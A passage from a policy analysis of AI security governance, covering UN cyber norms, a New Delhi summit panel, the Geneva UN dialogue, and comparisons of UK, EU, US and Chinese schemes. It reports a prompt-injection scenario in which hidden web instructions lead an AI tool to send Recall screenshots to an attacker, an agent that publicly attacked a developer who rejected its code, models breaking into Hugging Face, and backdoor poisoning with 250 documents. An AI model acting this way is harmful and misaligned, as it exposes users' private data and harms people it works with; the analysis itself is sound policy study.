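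Incident reporting depends on someone being able to see the incident. Rice and Lindsey Curtet rely on reports in which Google and OpenAI described how hackers had used their models, mostly for research, troubleshooting and writing. The companies could monitor this use because the models ran on their own servers, but no developer can monitor an open-weight model that a criminal has downloaded. Compulsory reports from developers would therefore mainly cover the models that are already easiest to monitor, and investigators would also need reports from victims.

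The UN norms apply to states, but private companies build and test most of the strongest models. A norm against attacking hospitals does not cover how a company should contain a model during a test. The EU AI Act and the US bills address developers directly and are more useful for this kind of accident.

The cyber process was also slow. Six groups of government experts worked on it at the UN between 2003 and 2021, and the norms are still voluntary. In February 2025, the report's experts had seen no entirely new type of attack and expected AI mainly to make attacks faster, more frequent and easier for beginners. This main finding about the threat was out of date within seventeen months, by which time models had broken into Hugging Face, apparently without anyone choosing it as a target.

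Some existing rules and institutions still look useful. International law applies to a state's cyber operations whether or not the state uses AI, and the networks of emergency response teams that share warnings about ordinary attacks could share warnings about AI too. The UN has launched a permanent forum on digital security, which Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* describes. Governments could discuss AI-enabled attacks there without first negotiating a new institution.

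### Confidentiality, integrity and availability in New Delhi

Two digital rights groups, Access Now and Global Partners Digital, organised a panel on AI and cybersecurity at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The speakers came from Signal (an encrypted messaging service), the Danish foreign ministry, the OECD and the two organising groups. The panel included no frontier developers or security vendors.

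Alejandro Mayoral Baños opened the session with the three goals that security specialists use to sort risks and gave each a human rights meaning, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026).

| Goal | Usual meaning | Meaning in New Delhi | Example from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read the data | Privacy and encryption | A Windows feature that stores pictures of the user's screen |
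| Integrity | Nobody changes the data without permission | Accurate information and democratic debate | An AI agent that published an attack on a software developer |
| Availability | The system works when people need it | Access to essential services and to public life | Dependence on a handful of AI companies |

The first meaning fits the term easily, but the second stretches it. If someone posts a lie on their own website, nobody has tampered with any data, so a security engineer would consider the site's integrity intact. The wider meaning lets campaigners put disinformation on the security agenda, but it could also let governments treat speech as a security offence. China's assessment already counts false information as a security risk.

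Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital said that during talks on the UN Cybercrime Convention, many states wanted to criminalise some kinds of expression because people had used technology to spread them. Her organisation and its allies defeated the idea, but she expected it to return because of AI.

Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, spoke about availability, saying that 34 countries hold all the world's computing power for AI. She objected to leaving innovation to "20 people across 7 companies". She wanted more countries to be able to build on open models, though she accepted that these carry risks. Her worry about dependence looked more pressing four months later, after the US restrictions on Anthropic's models.

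### Signal's warning about agents

Udbhav Tiwari, a vice president at Signal, started with OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can use a person's files and online accounts. He said that five years earlier, no company would have accepted an internet-connected program with that much access. He thought companies were now deploying such programs because they were labeled "AI". Ordinary software usually goes wrong because of a bug, but an agent may do damage because its model calculated that the action was right.

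Tiwari's main example was Microsoft Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds so that the user can search past activity. The screenshots stay on the computer but can include passwords and every Signal message the user opens. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page, an AI tool with access to the screenshots might send them to the attacker. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not after the receiving device has taken a screenshot of it. He called this by far the biggest threat to end-to-end encryption that Signal had seen.

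He proposed remedies that don't depend on making models more reliable. When someone types a banking password, phones already switch to a keyboard that doesn't learn from what is typed. Similarly, an app could mark its contents as sensitive, and the operating system would make an AI tool ask the user before reading them. Agents would also have to request access to photos or contacts separately, as phone apps do. Today many agents use accessibility settings, which were designed for people who need screen readers and let an agent see and control everything at once.

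These ideas resemble the European standard's rule on permissions. They would limit the damage from prompt injection but not prevent it. Their weakness is that people who see many permission requests tend to approve them without reading them.

Tiwari also told the panel about an OpenClaw agent that offered a code change to an open-source project. When the developer rejected it, the agent wrote a blog post criticising him and promoted it online. Tiwari found it hard to think of any recommendation that would have prevented this, since writing code and publishing text are normal functions of the program. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now had pointed out earlier in the session that people had directed some of OpenClaw's supposedly independent behaviour, so the story should be treated with some caution.

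### Rights, regulation and customer pressure

Chima feared that companies and governments would fix weaknesses for large firms and other powerful users first. People who depend on public welfare systems would wait longest, though AI errors may affect them most. Engtoft added that visible failures would further reduce trust in public institutions. Lea Kaspar, who heads Global Partners Digital, drew a lesson from earlier disputes over encryption, saying that governments had made systems weaker by treating privacy as something to trade for security.

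The panel disagreed about what would make companies change. Tiwari doubted that laws could force good security, because "the industry will capture the standards". He preferred pressure from large customers such as banks, and cited Recall, which Microsoft delayed by a year and improved after criticism. But anybody could understand what was wrong with Recall, whereas a bank can't complain about a poisoned model if it doesn't know about the poisoning.

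Nikolas Schmidt of the OECD wasn't sure he agreed about regulation. He pointed to a reporting framework under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which leading developers publicly describe how they manage risks and test their models with simulated attacks. He argued that companies take part because they want customers to trust them. The reports make companies easier to compare, but each company writes its own.

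Chima wanted AI negotiators to learn what cyber diplomats had already agreed. He recalled that a company's campaign for a "digital Geneva Convention" had horrified government lawyers because it implied that the existing conventions didn't apply online. He also wanted to connect AI and cybersecurity specialists, who have built separate incident reporting systems that don't work together. This incompatibility is a practical obstacle to the Paris proposal, which would extend cyber reporting to AI.

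Engtoft said that the summit was nearly over, so the session probably came too late to affect what governments agreed there. Chima suggested taking up incident reporting after the summit, including at the UN.

### What countries tabled in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly created it to be open to every government, unlike the G7 or the invitation-only summits. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations.

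Governments were the only group to put capacity building first in written submissions beforehand, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities at the opening (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

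Security came up mainly in a session on 7 July, which also covered how to make different countries' rules work together. The table is based on the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

| Speaker | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Latvia | Compatible records of where training data came from, and shared reporting of incidents, including corrupted data |
| Lithuania | Build protection against attacks into AI from the beginning |
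| France | Work together on independent evaluation of models before release |
| Costa Rica | Before the 2027 session, agree common terms and compatible incident reports, and work towards accepting one another's tests |
| Pakistan | Write safety norms under the UN, and share tools so that poorer countries can test models themselves |
| Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation | Set stricter standards for agents as they become more autonomous, as with self-driving cars |
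| A researcher at Australia's CSIRO, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI | Require independent testing, and don't allow deployment above a risk level that the government sets |
| WITNESS, a human rights group | Set up compatible ways to show where images and video came from, with independent checks |

Latvia raised the most specific security problem. While collecting text for an open European language model, its developers had to remove millions of articles that came from a coordinated disinformation network. Latvia's delegate said the developers had no shared standard for recording where data came from and no channel for warning others. A warning system would help with known sources, though it might miss a few hundred poisoned documents like those Souly and colleagues planted.

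The CSIRO researcher's proposal is the closest to the US bills because it would keep some systems off the market. She didn't say who would enforce it in a country without its own testers. Pakistan's delegate addressed that problem, arguing that a country can't trust a system it is unable to assess.

A software executive cited the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard for connecting AI systems to other tools, as an example of adding security too late. The protocol spread across the industry in about 18 months, but its designers had not worked out how to check whether an AI system was authorised to act, so developers had to add this afterwards. He still thought open standards could spread good security quickly, provided they solved problems companies actually have.

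The Dialogue in Geneva ended nine days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Speakers could cite the limited release of Mythos and the scientific panel's warning that nobody can guarantee an agent will follow instructions, but they had no public case on the scale of the break-in.

### From the session to the official summary

At the end of the session, its two chairs listed their main points, which included third-party testing, incident reports that let countries learn from one another's failures, and a shared baseline built from existing agreements.

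The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four broad areas of "emerging convergence" in the official summary: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of them includes a security measure. This may partly reflect what governments asked for beforehand, and 163 delegations can also agree more easily on a general point than on a duty to test models.

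Civil society coalitions wanted more definite commitments. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they called for AI that is secure by design throughout its life, and for the summary to include red lines against mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They also asked the organisers to attend the Internet Governance Forum before the next Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027.

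### Three meanings of "secure"

If a bank added an AI assistant to its phone app that could see the customer's screen, a security vendor would mostly ask whether criminals could take control of the assistant and how quickly the bank would notice. That was the main concern in the Paris report and at the Internet Governance Forum, where Kaspersky offered its guidelines. Vendors usually recommend better defence, which they also sell. In New Delhi, Engtoft disagreed with that emphasis and asked for systems that are secure by design "and not more cyber security products".

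Officials would ask for evidence for different reasons. France and the UK wanted reliable evaluations of powerful models. Lithuania was concerned about cyberattacks on public services, and Pakistan wanted to be able to check foreign systems without relying on the supplier's word. An assistant with excellent test results could satisfy France and the UK but not Pakistan if only its developer's home country could repeat the evaluation.

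Rights groups would start with the customer and ask why the assistant needs to see the screen at all. They would treat the bank and the government, as well as criminals, as possible threats. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the panellist who spoke for internet governance groups proposed human rights law as the common framework and wanted priorities to start with the communities at greatest risk.

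All three groups could support Tiwari's idea of an assistant that asks before it reads anything sensitive. They would find it harder to agree on logs, because the ones vendors and officials want would also contain customers' private messages.

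## What the cases share and where they differ

Seven of the nine cases concern a scheme that somebody has put into practice or drafted in some detail.

| Model | What it asks for | Who checks | Are the results public? | What happens on failure | Where advocates advanced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | 49 required and 23 recommended security measures | The company, or an auditor somebody pays | No | Nothing in law, though a customer may go elsewhere | A UK consultation, then a standards body |
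| G7 parts list | 50 facts about an AI system and its parts | The customer, if anyone | Only if the supplier publishes the list | Nothing | A closed group of cyber agencies |
| Signed evidence | A signature on the model's files, and sometimes on claims about it | The user's software | Yes, for published models | The software can reject the model | Industry coalitions |
| US voluntary testing | Access to models, often before release | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | Rarely | Nothing under the executive order | The White House and private talks with developers |
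| US bills | Tests, reviews or audits of the most capable models | A federal agency, or an evaluator the developer hires | Partly, through company reports | An order halting release, and fines in some bills | Congress |
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" security for high-risk systems; testing and "adequate" security for the most capable models | Mostly the provider, though officials can investigate | Mostly not | Fines or an order to withdraw | The EU legislature, then an expert-written code |
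| China's assessment | Minimum scores on training data, answers and refusals | The company, then the regulator | Filings are, scores aren't | The service can't launch to the public | Government ministries and a standards committee |

The other two cases, the Internet Governance Forum and the meetings in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva, mostly show how people present such measures.

### Open debates and binding rules

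Wider participation does not consistently go with weaker obligations in these cases. The Internet Governance Forum is open to almost everybody and imposes no obligations, while seven Chinese government bodies wrote rules that can keep a chatbot off the market. But the G7 agencies met in private and produced a list that nobody has to use. The White House showed its testing framework to a few companies and kept the text secret, and developers may still decline to take part. In the EU, more than 1,000 people contributed to a code that helps companies comply with a binding law.

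The order of events seems to matter more than the number of participants, though seven cases are too few to establish a rule. EU legislators set the duty first and left the details to be argued over later, so Meta could refuse to sign the code but was still bound by the Act. DSIT, the UK's technology department, consulted on a voluntary plan and then cited the 80% support for it as a reason not to make the measures compulsory.

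An open process can also attract a narrow group. ETSI listed no civil society organisations among the participants in its standard, and no consumer group appears in the minutes of the volunteers who discussed parts lists for AI. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, recall the economist George Stigler's explanation for this sort of imbalance. A regulated company has much at stake in a rule and each consumer has only a little, so the company works harder to shape it.

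### Where the binding criteria come from

All the compulsory schemes leave the required level of security to be set in other documents, so whoever writes those documents largely decides how strict the law is. China's measures contain no pass marks; a standards committee set them later. The EU Act relies on technical standards, and delays to those standards helped postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the US bills, an official would write the rules and licensed evaluators would propose their own tests.

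Companies therefore have good reason to argue over the wording of documents that nobody has to follow yet. In its response to the UK consultation, the trade association techUK pointed out that firms' failure to follow an earlier voluntary code had led to the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. It asked the government to be clearer about its plans this time, and wanted a code of practice to contain principles rather than prescriptive requirements. The G7 list may also gain influence indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the list could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU Act.

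### What an outsider can check

Someone with no contract and no access to a developer's servers can still verify the signature on a published model, see whether a company has a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and look for the filing number on a Chinese service. These checks establish who made something or whether some paperwork exists.

Outsiders can't check whether the training data was clean, whether staff follow the policy, or how well the developer guards its weights. Developers couldn't publish much about how they guard their weights without helping thieves. Outsiders can only partly check resistance to attack, because they can demonstrate a weakness but not the absence of one.

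Compulsory schemes give officials much more information but don't necessarily give the public more. EU signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and China doesn't publish test scores. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring a public report on each model, although companies could redact parts of it. Customers can negotiate for more information than the public gets. The bank in the running example could insist on a right to audit its chatbot vendor, but it would struggle to get the same right over the company that trained the model.

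### Four arguments that advocates repeat

Officials and companies often argue that people won't use AI unless they trust it, and that trust requires security. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, opened DSIT's reply to the consultation with this argument. *Trust in artificial intelligence*, a study of US, Chinese and EU documents, finds that governments combine practical problem-solving with appeals to emotion when they link trust to security.

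Signing supports this argument well, since a user who checks a signature learns something reliable about the file. The evidence on adoption supports it less well. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal complained in New Delhi that companies were deploying agents with access they would have refused any program five years earlier. If he is right, a lack of trust isn't holding those companies back. Chinese police also found weak passwords and leaks at services that had already filed with the regulator. A certificate that customers accept as proof of security benefits suppliers even if the certified products are no safer, in which case customers don't benefit.

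Another argument is that AI is software, so the methods that protect software should protect AI. Friedman and Leiserson quote the US cyber agency CISA making this point in 2023 to justify parts lists for models and data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group similarly argues that ordinary software parts lists remain valid for AI systems. The argument holds for libraries, servers and downloaded files. It works less well for what a model has learned, because companies can usually patch a software flaw, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

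The software precedent isn't a clear success either. Different tools produce very different parts lists for the same program, and the US government withdrew its attestation rule for software suppliers in January 2026. Security firms gain from the comparison because they can sell familiar services to new customers, and cyber agencies gain a leading role in a new field. Users may gain too, because DSIT describes its "secure by design" approach as placing responsibility on those who develop technology, which spares customers some of the work.

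National security is a particularly common argument in Washington, where people use it to argue for opposite policies. Representative Gottheimer cites it to support compulsory NSA reviews, while President Trump cites competition with China as a reason not to burden companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) looks at what AI companies told the government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted a plan that strengthened national security, and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. The paper argues that this framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to argue for.

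The cases on stolen weights and models' hacking ability support a national security argument, but that argument has much less bearing on whether a bank's supplier keeps a good inventory. Even someone who fully accepts it still has to decide whether careful testing or faster development protects the country better. That choice determines whether security agencies gain authority or developers gain freedom.

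Finally, advocates promise **a level playing field for firms**. ETSI tells companies that one standard costs less than many, and Representative Houchin prefers one federal law to fifty state laws. The EU Act does the most to level the field in practice, because it covers anyone who sells in the EU. But the same rule can cost a small company more relative to its size, as China's test questions probably do. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by scaling duties with revenue. The voluntary US scheme may put smaller developers at a disadvantage, since they fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Established firms stand to gain most from uniform rules, especially if the rules resemble their existing practices.

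### When an issue becomes a security matter

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out a theory of securitisation, the process of presenting an issue as a security matter. Someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state. If the audience accepts the claim, it will also accept urgent measures that would normally be out of the question, such as secrecy or bypassing the usual procedures. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real.

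The US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 are the closest match among the cases, because officials acted suddenly, gave no details of the danger and settled the matter in private. However, five Democratic senators questioned the legal basis for the restrictions, so the audience wasn't fully convinced.

Most of the other models look far more routine. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a later version of the theory that separates three ways of handling a danger. Officials may treat it as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, a risk that calls for precautions, or an ordinary political problem that involves trade-offs with other goods. The ETSI standard mostly treats danger as an ordinary problem, because a company may weigh the cost of a control against its own tolerance for risk. The EU Act is closer to treating it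 as a risk. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are trying to bring exceptional powers under ordinary rules. The act would allow emergency orders, but it would limit how long they last, give companies a hearing and stop other officials from restricting a model on the same grounds.

The danger is that governments use the language of security to expand their own power. *Securitising AI*, a study of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, argues that AI helps governments there legitimise themselves and control people, through predictive policing and biometric surveillance.

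### Studies of policy language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested the theory on 25 US texts from government bodies, technical organisations, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes and counted how often each code appeared. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report treated AI mainly as a matter of rivalry, with 696 references to China, while the order dealt mostly with managing risk. Scientists' statements tended to present AI as a danger to all of humanity.

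The difference between the two documents is large, but the sample is small, at 25 texts, all written before the events of 2025 and 2026. The researchers suspected that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration than under Biden's, but they had too few documents to be sure.

Carvão and colleagues chose a larger set of texts, 91 policies, and did most of the reading by computer. They wrote 31 descriptions of policy aims, grouped under five headings such as "safety and security" and "national security". They split each policy into 200-word passages, used a language model to measure how close each passage was in meaning to each description, and kept the best match. The 20 policies they had filed under safety and security scored an average of 54.7 out of 100 for national security and 53.3 for safety and security. A similar overlap appeared in a separate collection of 883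 documents.

This suggests that lawmakers rarely keep the two subjects apart, but some of the overlap comes from the method. Both headings include cybersecurity, so a cybersecurity policy scores on both. The scores also measure what a text discusses rather than what it requires, so an exemption from a security rule could score as high as the rule.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. It scores how often pairs of words appear within 15 words of each other, where 0 means no more often than chance would predict and 1 means always. The highest-scoring word paired with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the US texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, the highest-scoring word paired with *ānquán* (safety or security) was "stability" (0.242).

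Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, so agreement on principles won't produce compatible rules. China's assessment, with its tests of political content, fits that reading. The US result is much weaker than it looks, because "robustness" appears in only 15 of the overlapping stretches of text that the researchers counted. A single mention would produce that count if each stretch starts one word after the previous one. The EU result probably rests on about 65 mentions of "health".

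Other comparisons of the three powers also find obstacles to cooperation. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) studied how governments describe themselves and their rivals in strategy papers. They expect a sharper race between the US and China, with the EU as more of a bystander that hopes to lead on standards. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) proposes starting cooperation with narrow technical subjects where countries need the same thing. Parts lists and incident reports might qualify, since a poisoned dataset is a problem for anyone who uses it.

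### Real threats and the measures they justify

Advocates can reply that the attacks are real, even if the studies analyse only words. Models did break into Hugging Face, and 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that some threats are serious and add that a measure adopted for national reasons can protect other countries. For example, if the US made developers guard their weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal.

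This is a good reason to protect weights and test models for hacking ability, but a poor one for keeping the rules themselves secret, as the White House has done with its testing framework. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that many proposals don't need the language of emergency. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, and drug makers and airlines already have similar duties.

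### What security models leave out

A bank's loan system could withstand every known attack and still turn people down because of their race. Most advocates don't claim that security measures would prevent this. DSIT rejected suggestions about bias as outside the scope of its code. When Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, he wrote that its work did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said his department dealt with those issues elsewhere, for example through a programme that funds work on fairness.

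A narrow scope is defensible if the other work gets done, but critics think security is taking attention away from it. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, reads the similar US name change as a move from public accountability towards speed and competition. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 research papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

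The definitions explain part of that gap. Silva and Oduro put each paper in one category and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper on biased lending would normally count as ethics. Their finding that most frontier developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination doesn't depend on how they sorted the papers. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

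The EU Act and China's assessment do address discrimination. The EU Act treats security as one duty among several. The Chinese standard requires test questions on discrimination, but a model can answer many of them badly and still pass because the pass mark is an average over all risks.

Job losses get even less attention. None of the seven models addresses them, and their advocates don't claim that any does. In the policies that Carvão and colleagues studied, the word "workforce" was characteristic of industrial policy, so lawmakers seem to consider labour mainly as an economic question.

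Coverage of accidents varies more. ETSI defines AI security as part of cybersecurity, and the Paris report on AI risks left malfunctions aside. The EU's code requires signatories to assess the loss of control over a model, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report it. Those rules apply only to the most capable models and the most serious harms. If the bank's chatbot quoted the wrong interest rate to thousands of customers, with no attacker involved, the Chinese assessment is the only one of the seven governance models likely to have tested for the error beforehand. Its test questions must cover inaccurate answers about finance.
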